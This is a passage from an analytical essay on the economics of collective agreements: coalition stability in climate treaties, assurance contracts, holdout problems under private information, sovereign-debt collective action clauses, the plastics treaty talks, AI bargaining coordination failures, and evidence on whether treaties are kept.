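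A coalition of two is also stable in this example. Two countries making the small cut gain 0.5 each, and a third would get 1.5 by joining but 2 by staying out. The ten countries might therefore get stuck at two, although they would all prefer a coalition of ten. This is close to a stag hunt, so cheap talk could help. Karp and Simon thus show that the free-riding problem is not universal, and that its severity depends on how costs behave around the point where one more member leads the others to do more. Whether a particular problem has such a tipping point is an empirical question.

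Another criticism concerns the table's assumption that a country that leaves expects all the others to stay. Harstad also discusses models with "farsighted" members, who take into account that their departure may lead others to leave. Suppose that countries can leave but cannot return. If one country leaves a coalition of five, one of the remaining four also gains by leaving, so the coalition shrinks to three. The first leaver ends up with 6 instead of 8, so a farsighted member would stay. A coalition of eight also holds, because a departure would shrink it to five and leave the first leaver with 20 instead of 24.5. With ten countries, eight would stay in, and the total gain would be 308 instead of 48.

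These members need a lot of confidence in one another's reasoning, because if one of the eight expected the other seven to carry on, it would leave and collect 42. The argument also rules out rejoining, but outsiders can usually join real treaties later.

Members can also attract others by asking less of them. Harstad supposes that each member gives the other members' gains a weight w between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for the ambitious plan in the table. Each then cuts w(m − 1)c/b, and a coalition can have up to 1 + 2/w members. To keep all ten countries in, w can be at most 2/9, so each cuts 2 units instead of 9. Each country gains 16, for a total of 160, more than three times what the ambitious coalition of three achieves. This works only if the ten countries don't become more ambitious once everybody has joined. They would all gain by raising their cuts to 9 together, but then each would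 again do better by leaving.

### Clean technology and short agreements

*Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements* (Battaglini and Harstad, 2012) argues that a defect in the contract can hold a large coalition together. It considers treaties that limit emissions but cannot specify how much each country invests in clean technology. Economists call such contracts incomplete. A country that has invested heavily can cut emissions cheaply, so the others will ask it to cut more at the next negotiation. Countries expect this and invest too little when a negotiation is approaching, which is known as the hold-up problem.

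A large coalition avoids the problem by signing a long agreement. If one expected member stays out, the others may sign only a short agreement while they wait for it to return. They invest little during the short agreement, so the absent country suffers from higher emissions later. That makes free riding less attractive and allows more countries to join.

Harstad derives an upper limit of 3 + 2δ/(χ − δ) on the number of countries that can join when χ is greater than δ. Here δ is the weight that a country gives to the next period compared with this one, and χ measures how expensive clean technology is compared with using less energy. If δ is 0.9, up to nine members will stay when χ is 1.2, but only three when χ is 3. The remaining members must also prefer a short agreement to carrying on without the absent country, and at these values they do.

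In a reply with the same main title, *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements*, Eichner and Kollenbach pointed out that the argument requires clean technology to take a long time to build. Large dams take five to ten years on average and offshore wind farms between four and thirteen, but developers can build solar and onshore wind capacity in less than two. If quick technologies are cheap enough, countries can invest after they have agreed their emissions, so the threat of low investment disappears and the limit of three countries returns. Solar power already costs less than offshore wind, which counts against relying on this mechanism for climate agreements. Battaglini and Harstad's argument also assumes that countries keep to the emission limits they have signed.

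### Agreements that wait for enough members

Negotiators often try to deal with free riding through a minimum participation clause, under which an agreement binds nobody until a set number or share of the parties has joined. If the treaty in the ten-country example takes effect only when all ten join, a country that stays out gets nothing instead of 72, so it does better to join and gain 40.5.

Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009), in *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, asked why countries that want to free ride would accept a minimum participation clause. In their model, countries first choose the minimum, then decide whether to join, and then set their policies. The countries choose a minimum that makes a difference, but the resulting coalition includes only some of them. Many environmental treaties likewise have such clauses and still leave countries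 outside.

However, the clause requiring everybody to join works only if it binds the countries that have signed. If nine countries have signed and the tenth has not, the nine would gain 32 each by going ahead and nothing by honouring the clause. They would be tempted to drop it, and a tenth country that foresees this will wait. If they do honour it, any one country can block the whole treaty, which encourages countries to hold out.

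The same idea exists for private projects. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, imagines a town that must build a dike six feet high before a flood. A resident may refuse to help because he expects the others to build it without him, or because he expects them to fail and his work to be wasted. An assurance contract deals with the second reason, since work starts only if enough people sign up. If the mayor starts work only when everybody has signed, free riding becomes impossible as well. Yet all the residents may still refuse, because somebody who expects one neighbour not to sign has no reason to sign either.

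Tabarrok proposed to solve this by paying the people who signed if the project fails. He called this a dominant assurance contract, and it is also known as a refund bonus. Suppose a builder offers the ten households a deal. If all ten sign, each pays $10,000 and gets the flood wall. If anybody refuses, the builder pays $500 to each household that did sign. A household gains nothing by refusing. By signing, it gains $5,000 if everyone else signs and $500 if somebody else refuses, so it should sign whatever it expects the others to do. All ten therefore sign, and the builder makes $10,000 without paying any bonuses. If builders compete for the job, the price should fall towards $9,000 per household.

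There is some evidence that this works. In a summary on his publications page, *Alex Tabarrok's Forthcoming or Published Papers*, Tabarrok and his co-authors argue that most crowdfunding campaigns fail because ordinary assurance contracts leave people unsure whether others will give. In Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026), he reports that refund bonuses worked in his laboratory experiments with Tim Cason and Robertas Zubrickas. But in Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017), he suggested that while private builders could provide bridges and harbours this way, fleets and armies might need other institutions.

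The refund bonus answers the free-riding argument only under certain conditions. Somebody must be able to make the households pay and the builder refund them, which is easy in a town with courts and hard between governments. The project must have a natural size, such as a six-foot dike. To set a price that all the households will accept, the builder must also know what the project is worth to each of them.

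Tabarrok worked out what happens when the builder does not know how much each person values the project. Suppose each person's value is equally likely to be any amount between $0 and $1, and only that person knows it. In a large group, the builder does best by requiring about half of the people to sign, and the contract then succeeds only half the time. It also raises little money, because people pay in full only when they think their own signature may decide the outcome, and that becomes unlikely as the group grows. His formula implies that, after refunds, a builder can expect to collect about $2 from 100 people who value the project at $50 in total, and about $20 from 10,000 people who value it at $5,000 in total.

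*scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that these contracts would raise little in practice, mainly because it is hard to identify the people who value a good highly. Its author thought that advanced AI might do better by predicting more accurately what each party wants. That would help with the builder's pricing problem, provided that the parties let others learn what they want.

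## The view that holdouts and private information are the obstacle

Tabarrok's builder struggled because he could not tell what the project was worth to each person. This is a bigger problem when a deal needs everyone's consent, as the developer's purchase of the ten plots did, because each owner can gain by overstating the lowest price she would accept. Such a deal can fail even if negotiating takes no time or money and a court would enforce every contract.

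### The price of everyone's consent

Suppose a buyer needs every plot on a site and values the site at $0.8 million per plot. Only the owner of each plot knows her minimum price, which is equally likely to be any amount between $0 and $1 million. These minimums average $0.5 million, so a sale usually creates a gain of about $0.3 million per plot.

The buyer cannot tell the owners apart, so she offers them all the same price. Even if she offers 0.8, which leaves her no profit, each owner accepts with probability 0.8, and all n accept with probability 0.8ⁿ.

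| Owners | Chance that the sale is worthwhile | Chance that all accept 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92% | 64% |
| 10 | 99.97% | 11% |
| 50 | almost 100% | 0.0014% |

With more owners, high and low minimums average out, so the sale is more likely to be worthwhile, but somebody's minimum is also more likely to be above 0.8.

The buyer might do better by asking each owner for her minimum price and paying exactly that if the total is affordable. With fifty owners, honest answers would add up to about 25, and the buyer could pay up to 40. But an owner who expects the others to be honest can safely add 5 to her price, since the total would still be only about 30. If all fifty do this, the total comes to about 275 and the buyer does not buy.

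Better-designed rules do not help much. Suppose some procedure sold the fifty plots whenever a sale was worthwhile. One owner's answer would almost never change the outcome, so an owner with a minimum of 0.2 could claim a minimum of 1 and get the same terms as an owner who really had one. Since that owner will not sell for less than 1, the buyer would have to pay everyone about 1, or about 50 in total for a site worth 40 to her. If each plot were worth more than 1 to her, she could pay everyone 1 without asking about their minimums.

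### Two theorems

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that the problem exists even with one buyer and one seller. They assumed that each side knows only its own value for an object, that the two values are independent, and that their ranges overlap, so either side might value the object more. They also assumed that either side can refuse to take part and that no outsider adds money. Under these conditions, no way of bargaining leads to a sale in every case where the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

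For example, suppose both values are equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 1. Both sides name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade halfway between the two. In equilibrium, a seller whose minimum is 0.3 asks for 0.45, and a buyer who would pay up to 0.5 offers about 0.42. They don't trade, although a sale would have created a gain of 0.2. In general, they trade only if the buyer's value is at least 0.25 above the seller's, and no other voluntary procedure produces a larger average gain. To get every worthwhile trade, an outsider would have to add a subsidy of 1/6, which is as much as the two would gain on average from perfect bargaining.

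The theorem covers even procedures that nobody has invented yet, because of an argument called the revelation principle. Any negotiation can be replaced by a broker who asks both sides for their true values and then plays the strategies they would have used. The outcome is the same, and neither side gains by lying to the broker, since a gain would mean its original strategy was not its best. So it is enough to check the procedures in which people answer a broker honestly, and none of them gets every trade right.

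Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, studied a yes-or-no decision that needs everybody's agreement, where each party privately knows how much it would gain or lose from a yes. Under mild conditions, if the parties' values are independent, the chance of reaching a worthwhile agreement falls towards zero as the number of parties grows. This can happen even when everybody knows that yes is the efficient answer.

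Together, the theorems show that no bargaining procedure can be voluntary, need no outside subsidy and always reach the efficient outcome when the parties have private information of this kind. Software agents would not change this, since the theorems hold even when the parties can exchange any number of messages for free.

The theorems do not show that most bargains fail. In the example with one buyer and one seller, the deals that fall through are the ones with little to gain, so the best procedure still achieves about 84% of the possible gains. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee 2007) shows that posting a fixed price can secure at least half of the gains if the buyer's median value is above the seller's median cost. There is no similar guarantee when a deal needs the agreement of many parties.

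Segal and Whinston (2013), in *Property Rights and the Efficiency of Bargaining*, showed that these results follow from one theorem and reviewed cases it does not cover. In a market with many buyers and sellers of similar objects, the loss shrinks towards zero as the market grows, because anybody who asks too much loses the sale to someone else. A developer who could build equally well on any of a hundred sites would therefore have little to fear from holdouts. Two partners who each own part of a business can also bargain efficiently in some cases, because neither knows in advance whether he will buy or sell, and so each has less reason to push the price up or down.

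Private information can also come out over time. *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Cramton 1984) modelled a buyer and a seller who make offers over many rounds. Those who expected larger gains were more impatient and settled earlier, so a party could show by waiting, but not by talk alone, that it expected to gain less. Information came out faster when delay did the parties more harm. If agents make it painless to keep a negotiation open, as the forecast by Shahidi and co-authors suggests, some parties may bluff for longer.

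Personal agents may not remove the private information itself, because owners can mislead their own agents. Krier suggests using cryptography to combine people's preferences without exposing the details, including zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. Such a proof could show that an agent had reported what its owner told it, but not that the owner had told it the truth. An owner who expects an offer from a developer may start exaggerating to her agent how much she loves the garden.

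### The bargaining club and the tax

In the bargaining club that Krier proposes, each homeowner privately tells the software the least she would accept, and the software turns the answers into a single take-it-or-leave-it price for the developer. If the developer accepts, all the owners receive a common clearing price. He argues that each owner does best to answer honestly, because overstating her minimum may prevent the deal and doesn't increase her payment.

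This depends on how the software sets the price. If every owner must be willing to sell at that price, it must be at least the highest minimum. The owner with the highest minimum can then raise everyone's payment by overstating that minimum. Even if all the owners are honest, the highest of ten minimums is below 0.8 only 11% of the time, so the club does no better than the buyer did on her own.

If the software uses the average instead, about 0.5, the developer can nearly always afford it, but about half the owners would receive less than their plots are worth to them, and they could leave. The software could also pay each owner her stated minimum plus an equal share of what is left of the developer's budget. Everyone would then be willing to sell, but in a club of ten, an owner who overstates her minimum by 0.1 receives 0.09 more, provided the deal goes through.

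The club becomes much more effective if a majority can bind the rest. At a price of 0.8, the chance that at least two-thirds of the owners accept is 88% with ten owners and 99% with fifty. Adding owners now makes a sale more likely, whereas under unanimity it made one almost impossible. But the rule can also force through a bad sale. Suppose seven of the ten owners have a minimum price of 0.7 and the other three, who grew up there, have a minimum of 2. The plots are worth 10.9 to the owners and only 8 to the buyer, but the seven vote to sell and the other three are bound by the vote.

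Owners could voluntarily adopt a majority rule before any developer appears, when few of them know whether they will want to sell. But an owner who already knows that she won't want to sell has no reason to agree to it, and a developer who needs every plot still needs hers.

Krier's other safeguard is a tax modelled on a proposal by the economist Arnold Harberger. An owner who claims that her house is worth $10 million pays tax on $10 million. Krier thinks this would soon make exaggeration painful, but that depends on the rate. Suppose an owner who would accept $300,000 demands $1 million. At 2% a year, she would pay $20,000 in tax instead of $6,000. The extra $14,000 a year buys her a chance to gain $700,000, so she could bluff for a long time. A much higher rate would discourage her, but it would also hurt a neighbour whose house really is worth $2 million to him.

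A Harberger tax usually also requires the owner to sell to anyone who offers the price she has declared. This gives her a much stronger reason to be honest, since she could lose the house if she declares too little and would pay more tax if she declares too much. It also takes away her right to refuse. Even without this rule, someone must have the power to collect the tax, because a bluffer would not pay it voluntarily.

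Krier adds that people who persistently overbid could lose voting weight, and that a coalition that vetoes a project should reimburse those who would have gained from it, such as future tenants. Losing voting weight matters only if the remaining votes can bind the owner. It takes a court or a tax office to collect compensation from somebody who never agreed to pay it, and the tenants' agents would have reason to overstate the loss. Krier also suggests that other residents could bargain directly with the holdouts. This needs no compulsion, but it gives the holdouts more people to extract money from.

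The law can also compel owners through a liability rule, which lets one party take or damage something but requires that party to pay a set sum. Segal and Whinston compared this rule with ordinary ownership. With one buyer and one seller, the best sum was the other party's average value, and the rule then worked better than giving either of them ordinary ownership. Applied to the fifty plots, it would let the buyer take the site for 0.5 a plot. She would be right to do so almost every time, though about half the owners would be worse off. This doesn't make compulsion a mistake, but the parts of Krier's scheme that would restrain holdouts rely on the state more than the word "voluntary" suggests.

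### Majority voting on sovereign debt

Governments that cannot repay their bonds usually ask bondholders to exchange them for new ones that pay less or pay later. Creditors may gain as a group, since the government might otherwise repay very little. But many bonds issued under New York law long required each holder's consent to any change in the payment terms. A holder who refused kept the full claim and could sue for it, while free riding on the other creditors, whose losses left the government more able to pay him. A large group of creditors refused Argentina's 2005 exchange offer and fought the country in court for years.

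In 2001 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) proposed a bankruptcy-style procedure for states. Gregory Makoff, who spent more than twenty years advising companies and countries on restructuring their debts, recalls in *The Case for CAC-Based Reforms* that market observers called the proposal a "nuclear bomb solution". By 2003 the IMF had dropped it in favour of collective action clauses (CACs), which are provisions in a bond that let a large majority of holders accept new payment terms on behalf of all. Makoff found these clauses simple and effective in his own work.

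Early collective action clauses applied to each bond separately. Buchheit and Gulati (2020), in *The Argentine Collective Action Clause Controversy*, explain that if changing a bond's terms requires the consent of holders of 75% of its value, a creditor who buys 25% of that bond can block the change. On a $400 million bond trading at 30 cents on the dollar, that would cost $30 million.

In 2014 an industry body published "enhanced" clauses that pool votes across many bonds. A government can hold a single vote, in which approval by holders of 75% of the total value binds everybody, but it must then make all holders the same offer. Or it can hold a two-step vote, which needs two-thirds of the total and more than half of each bond. Galli and Guibaud (2021) note in *Creditor Heterogeneity and the Optimal Use of Enhanced Collective Action Clauses* that Argentina and Ecuador were the first to test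 these clauses, in 2020, and that both surprised observers by choosing the two-step vote.

Argentina negotiated almost entirely over Zoom because the pandemic had just begun. According to a commentary in The Japan Times (2021), creditors holding 93.5% of the debt accepted the offer, and the clauses raised the share restructured to 99%. All of the bonds with the 2014 clauses were restructured. The deal cut the average interest rate from about 7% to almost 3% and saved the country more than $37 billion over ten years.

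The negotiations also showed how a government could abuse the clauses. Argentina's first offer allowed it to drop bonds from the pool after seeing the votes, which could help it reach the required majority. OMFIF's *Argentina and creditors enter new round* (2020) warned that the talks might undermine the new clauses, and Argentina accepted limits on the tactic before the deal closed.

This is good evidence that consent rules matter in their own right. Negotiating by video call may have been cheap, but it could not have bound the last 6.5%. The clauses may also have encouraged some of the 93.5% to accept, since refusing is less attractive when others can bind you. *Restructuring Sovereign Bonds*, a study of 23 restructurings since 1994, found that the clauses reduced the risk of holdouts, though voting bond by bond was not enough to secure high participation. It also found more holdouts where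 creditors faced larger losses, as one would expect if they were weighing the offer rather than failing to hear about it.

The clauses work because creditors accept them when they buy the bond, before anybody knows who will want to refuse, and because a court will apply them. Ecuador's restructuring produced the first New York court ruling on the 2014 clauses, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Litigation in the Age of Collective Action Clauses*. The IMF's *The International Architecture for Resolving Sovereign Debt Involving Private-Sector Creditors* (2020) judged the contractual approach largely effective, but noted that a large stock of older bonds lacked enhanced clauses and that loans often had no majority rule for payment terms. New York legislators proposed to insert clauses into existing bonds by law, which would be a stronger form of compulsion because the holders of those bonds never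 agreed to the clauses.

### The plastics treaty

Treaty talks usually have no such clause. In March 2022 the UN Environment Assembly set up a committee to write a binding treaty on plastic pollution, with a timetable of about two years. Delegates never agreed on the committee's draft rule 38.1, which covers voting when they cannot reach consensus. They left it in square brackets, so in practice a few determined states can block the text.

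The main dispute is whether the treaty should limit plastic production. The talks were supposed to end in Busan, South Korea, in December 2024. They resumed in Geneva in August 2025, with delegates from 183 states, and again ended without a treaty. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 5–15 August 2025* (2025) quotes Colombia's complaint that the talks were "consistently blocked by a small number of states". Fiji blamed delays on an overreliance on consensus, while India and Viet Nam insisted on keeping consensus. Afterwards many countries proposed moving to majority voting, according to Nation Thailand's *Global plastics pact stalls, petroleum producers reject plastic reduction* (2025).

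The latest formal session, on 7 February 2026, offered a direct comparison of consensus and voting. The committee needed a new chair, and three months of consultations had not produced one. Saudi Arabia wanted to choose by consensus, but the rules allowed a secret ballot for elections. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 7 February 2026* (2026) reports that Julio Cordano of Chile won on the second ballot, by 92 votes to 53, within a day. Argentina asked that nobody treat the vote as a precedent. Choosing a chair was much easier to settle by majority, though, because it obliges nobody to produce less plastic.

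By December 2026, about 100 countries wanted the treaty to address growing production, while the United States, Saudi Arabia and other oil producers opposed any limit. Cordano had written a negotiating paper that would let delegates leave production out of the treaty. KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits* reported that he defended the paper by saying everybody had to be able to accept the treaty in the end. Environmental groups said the paper favoured the plastics industry. Talks are due to resume in Nairobi in March 2027.

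The plastics treaty talks partly fit the holdout view. Under consensus, a minority can weaken the terms, and the others must accept that or have no treaty. But private information seems to play a small role, because everyone knows why an oil exporter dislikes limits on plastic. Some of the blocking may be entirely sincere. The talks also suffered from ordinary bargaining problems. Delegates left Geneva with four versions of the text, and one said the truly constructive conversations began only on the final day, in a group of 15 countries. Better negotiating tools might help with these problems.

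Majority voting would end each state's power to block the text, but it would not bind the states that lost the vote, since each government still decides whether to join. The oil producers could stay outside the treaty and go on selling plastic while the others cut back. A bondholder who loses a vote has already agreed to the clause that makes the result binding, and a court will enforce it. Without a similar way to bind states, a treaty adopted by majority vote may turn holdouts into free riders.

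### When both sides bargain well

Bargaining can also break down over who should give way, even if the parties hide nothing from each other. Suppose two companies want to adopt the same procedure for testing models. Each prefers the one it has already built, but would rather use the other's than have no common procedure.

| Choosing a common test | Company B: A's test | Company B: B's test |
|---|---|---|
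| **Company A: A's test** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Company A: B's test** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Unlike the stag hunt, this game has no outcome that both like best. If neither can tell what the other will do, there is an equilibrium in which each insists on its own test 60% of the time. They then fail to agree 52% of the time, and each gets 1.2 on average, less than the 2 it would get if both settled on the other's test.

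*Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, an article from a research group called the Center on Long-Term Risk, applies this problem to powerful AI systems that bargain on behalf of different developers or states. It argues that superhuman bargaining skill would not be enough to prevent disaster, because skill does not determine which of several reasonable agreements to choose. One system might seek the largest total gain and another an equal split. If each had committed to rejecting anything it considered unfair, to avoid being exploited, the talks could end in war even though both would have preferred either agreement.

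Miettinen and Vanberg (2024), in *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining*, found a related effect in a model with no private information. Before each round, players could declare a minimum share, which had some chance of becoming binding. This led to wasteful delays only under unanimity, and not under any other voting rule, even one that required all but one player to agree. Under those other rules, a player who demands too much risks being left out of the deal. That risk doesn't arise with only two parties, because there is no deal without both.

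The parties' expectations can conflict about facts as well as fairness. The standard theory of bargaining with private information assumes that both sides start with the same beliefs about how likely each possibility is, and that each knows this. If this assumption fails, one side may make a serious threat that the other takes for a bluff. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that the beliefs of AI systems could depend on accidents of their training, and that two systems might keep disagreeing because evidence about an opponent often fits both views.

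The article draws an analogy with people. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, both get nothing. Average offers from Western university students were usually between 42% and 48%, while averages across fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%. An offer that seems normal in one place may therefore be rejected in another. Studies of people from different cultures playing together mostly found less cooperation than within a culture, but the article treats this as weak evidence because distrust of strangers could also explain it.

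The Center on Long-Term Risk accepts that very capable systems might work out a fair principle together, but points out that any principle favours one side over another, so the systems would face the same difficulty in bargaining over which to choose. It suggests that developers deal with the problem early, by making their systems compatible or building one jointly. Agreeing on an arrangement should be easier now because developers do not yet know which one would favour them.

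I find the logic convincing, but it shows only that skill does not guarantee agreement. People settle many such disputes by splitting the difference or following custom, and AI systems trained on human writing may have picked up the same habits. How often they would fail to agree is an empirical question that a two-by-two game cannot answer. In the game, though, neither company gains by switching once they have settled on a test, so they need nobody to enforce the agreement.

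## Do agreements hold without penalties?

Once two companies have settled on a common test, neither gains by dropping it. Most promises are harder to keep. A country saves money by not making the pollution cuts it promised, and a household that promised $9,000 for a flood wall would rather keep the money. The three views have different implications for such promises. If negotiation costs are the main obstacle, parties that reach an agreement should mostly keep their word. If free riding is the obstacle, parties should cheat whenever they gain from it, and agreements without penalties should either fail or require little. The holdout view is mainly about consent, so it makes no clear prediction about what happens after everybody has signed.

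The test is clearest among parties that have no court above them.

### The threat to stop cooperating

Parties that deal with each other repeatedly can punish a cheat by ending their cooperation. Suppose the ten countries from the earlier table each decide in every period whether to make the cut they promised. If all ten cut 9 units, each gains 40.5 per period. A country that secretly cuts nothing avoids the 40.5 cost of its own cuts and still benefits from the others' cuts, so it gains 81. It would gain only 72 by openly staying out, because the others reduce their cuts when a country leaves but not when it cheats unnoticed. For this reason, Harstad considers compliance potentially harder to achieve than participation.

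Suppose that the others respond to any breach by never cooperating again, a strategy that game theorists call a grim trigger. The cheater gets 81 once and nothing afterwards, while a country that keeps its word gets 40.5 in every period. How the two compare depends on δ, the weight on the next period, which economists call the discount factor. A steady 40.5 is worth 40.5/(1 − δ) in total, so keeping the agreement pays if

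40.5/(1 − δ) ≥ 81,

which means that δ must be at least ½. In Harstad's model, this threshold for full cooperation is the same whatever the number of countries and whatever the costs.

Cheating pays more if it is hard to see. If the others notice a breach only after k periods, the cheater collects 81 in each of them, which is worth 81 × (1 − δᵏ)/(1 − δ). Full cooperation then holds only if

δᵏ ≥ ½.

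To deter cheating when the discount factor is 0.95, the other parties must notice it within 13 periods, since 0.95¹³ is 0.513 but 0.95¹⁴ is 0.488, which is below one half. With a discount factor of 0.8, they have only three periods. If a period is a year, 13 years is plenty of time to spot a new coal plant. But a party that cares mostly about the next few months may find cheating worthwhile even if the others notice it quickly.

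When detection is slower, the parties can still sustain smaller cuts. The largest cut that holds is 2δᵏ times the ideal one. If the others needed 27 periods to notice a breach and the discount factor were 0.95, δᵏ would be about ¼, and each country could credibly promise to cut 4.5 units instead of 9. Each would still gain 30.4 per period, three-quarters of the full gain.

Verification doesn't have to be perfect either. Harstad extends the model to breaches that the others only sometimes notice and to temporary punishments. In the ten-country example, a country gains 40.5 by cheating once. At a discount factor of 0.95, the loss from the next ten periods without cooperation is about 7.6 times that gain, so a 14% chance that the others notice is enough to deter cheating. A one-period punishment would not deter it even if detection were certain, because the loss would equal the gain but come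 a period later, and so count for slightly less.

### A punishment that hurts the punishers

If one of the ten cheats and the other nine carry on, each of the nine still gains 31.5 per period. If the nine end cooperation to punish the cheater, they lose 283.5 in total and the cheater loses 81. The cheater can then propose that everybody forget the breach and start again, which would make all ten better off. If it expects them to accept, it has little reason to comply in the first place. This is why Barrett's 1994 model allowed only punishments that the countries would not later agree to drop.

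The nine might require the cheater, as a condition of its return, to make its usual cut of 9 units for a while as they cut less. But they would be worse off than under full cooperation unless each still cut at least 7 units. If they did, a cheater that ignored the offer would get 63 per period, more than the 40.5 it gets by cooperating. The nine would need to ask for much more, for instance that the cheater cut 21 units for one period while they each cut 3. That works in theory, but a government that wouldn't cut 9 units is unlikely to agree to cut 21.

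With four countries the problem is much smaller. Each cuts 3 units under full cooperation and gains 4.5. If one cheats, the other three can reduce their cuts to 1 unit each without losing anything, as long as the cheater makes its usual cut. A cheater that refused would get only 3 per period, so it does better to make the cut and return to the agreement. This is another reason to expect small groups to keep agreements that large ones would break.

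Earlier investments can also weaken the threat to pollute again. A country that has built a lot of wind power gains little by going back to coal, so other countries may doubt that it would do so to punish cheating. Harstad finds that the best agreement that countries will keep must sometimes limit investment in clean technology and punish countries that invest too much. In other cases it requires extra investment, because a country with plenty of clean energy has less reason to cheat.

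The grim trigger is probably more useful for finding the limits of cooperation than for describing behaviour. Elinor Ostrom (1998) reported in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* that people in her experiments were willing to pay to punish cheats, but did not do so by giving up on cooperation for good.

### Why states mostly keep their treaties

Many international lawyers believe that states keep most of their treaties, although penalties for breaking them are rare. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) argues that states have good reasons to comply without being threatened. Governments cannot reconsider every rule every day, so officials follow the rules by routine, and any official who proposes an open breach has to persuade all the others. States also help write the treaties they sign, and often discover what they want while doing so. For example, before one environmental negotiation,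 the US State Department had to clear its position with nine other government bodies.

On this account, most breaches come from unclear terms, from governments that lack the money or expertise to do what they promised, and from social or economic changes beyond their control. The remedies are better ways to settle disputes, technical and financial help, and more transparency. Chayes and Chayes thought military and economic sanctions were costly, hard to organise and of doubtful use. Ronald Mitchell, another scholar of this "managerial" school, added that a state that retaliates with its own breach also hurts the states that kept their word, as the nine countries would.

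Chayes and Chayes treated states' tendency to comply as a working assumption, because they thought nobody could measure compliance in general. They asked, for example, how to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied that compliance would be high even if penalties mattered a great deal, because states avoid promises they would be tempted to break. They imagined a school board member whose district has cut orchestra rehearsals by 75%. She counts about as many mistakes at concerts there as in a district that kept its rehearsals, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier music. Judging a treaty therefore requires knowing how far it makes states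 depart from what they would have done without it, which Downs and colleagues call the depth of cooperation.

In one example, two countries each charge tariffs of 100%. At a discount factor of 0.95, an agreement to lower tariffs by 5% would hold if any breach led to two periods of high tariffs. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, because the gain from cheating grows faster than the benefit of the agreement. Even the threat of a permanent trade war could not sustain a cut of more than 37.19%.

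The history of arms control partly supports them. The first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of land-based missile launchers at roughly the existing level. The second required both sides to remove some launchers but left room for the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%. Chayes and Chayes themselves mention a similar case, in which members of the international whaling convention kept fully to their quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

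Trade agreements became stricter as they became more ambitious. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), either party to a dispute could veto a ruling, and members authorised retaliation only once. When members agreed to much deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also created the World Trade Organization, where a ruling stood unless every member rejected it. This fits the idea that deeper commitments need stronger penalties, but the same governments chose both, so the penalties may not have caused the cooperation.

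Three treaties from the end of the Cold War count against Downs and colleagues' argument, because they required large cuts in weapons without providing for penalties. One of them eliminated a whole class of missiles from Europe. Downs and colleagues accept that such deep agreements exist, but suggest that these were less deep than they looked because the Soviet system was collapsing and would have cut its forces anyway. That seems less convincing for the missile treaty, which was signed in 1987, four years before the Soviet Union dissolved. Although that treaty had no penalties, it allowed each side's inspectors into the other's territory, so a breach would have been hard to hide for long.

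The causes of breaches are also disputed. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s limited the size of warships. The Japanese cruiser Atago and an Italian cruiser each exceeded their announced size by 20%, and two American aircraft carriers each weighed about 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000. Some of the treaty's terms were vague, but the tonnage limits were clear, and all three countries could have built smaller ships. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics discouraged a response to those it knew about.

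The Gothenburg Protocol of 1999, which limits air pollution in Europe, is a more recent test. Its terms were clear, the parties had enough time to meet their obligations, and states with more political capacity did not comply better than others. The managerial explanations therefore fit this case poorly, although they may still hold for poorer countries or vaguer treaties.

Both schools value verification. Chayes and Chayes argued that a state will hesitate to cheat if the others are likely to find out, even when it expects no sanctions. Downs and colleagues thought that exposure matters mainly because of the reaction it provokes. The repeated game is closer to Downs and colleagues' view, since detection matters there only because the others then stop cooperating. But the game leaves out other deterrents, such as an official's dread of embarrassment at the next meeting.

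### What treaties have achieved

High compliance does not show that a treaty changed anything. Steven Hoffman of York University in Canada and his co-authors looked for evidence of treaties' effects in a 2022 review in the journal PNAS. According to Hoffman's summary, *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, published by Democracy Without Borders, they searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that had estimated a treaty's effects numerically. They could pool the results of 82 of these, and the analysis covered 53 treaties.

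The studies measured outcomes as different as child labour and pollution, so the team converted every estimate into a z-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) and averaged these within each of six fields. This makes the studies comparable, but a z-statistic measures how clearly an effect stands out from chance and is only a weak guide to its size.

Only treaties on trade and finance consistently did what their members intended. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average. Some results were the opposite of what was intended. Poirier and Hoffman note in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that studies linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to more child labour, but the GATT to less. They suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic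 rewards, knowing they will face few consequences for ignoring them.

The team also compared treaties outside trade and finance with and without four kinds of mechanism. Treaties with complaint procedures, oversight bodies or transparency rules did no better than treaties without them, but those with enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, did better. This supports Downs and colleagues. The transparency result is a particular problem for the managerial school, which relies heavily on transparency.

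The case for penalties is less clear for trade and finance treaties, which worked with or without an enforcement mechanism, according to Poirier in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*. If a trade partner breaks its word, a country can raise tariffs against it without harming other partners or waiting for a committee, so trade agreements may carry an unwritten penalty. A country that cuts pollution cannot withhold the cleaner air from one neighbour that breaks an agreement. This difference would explain why formal penalties mattered only outside trade, though the review did not test this explanation.

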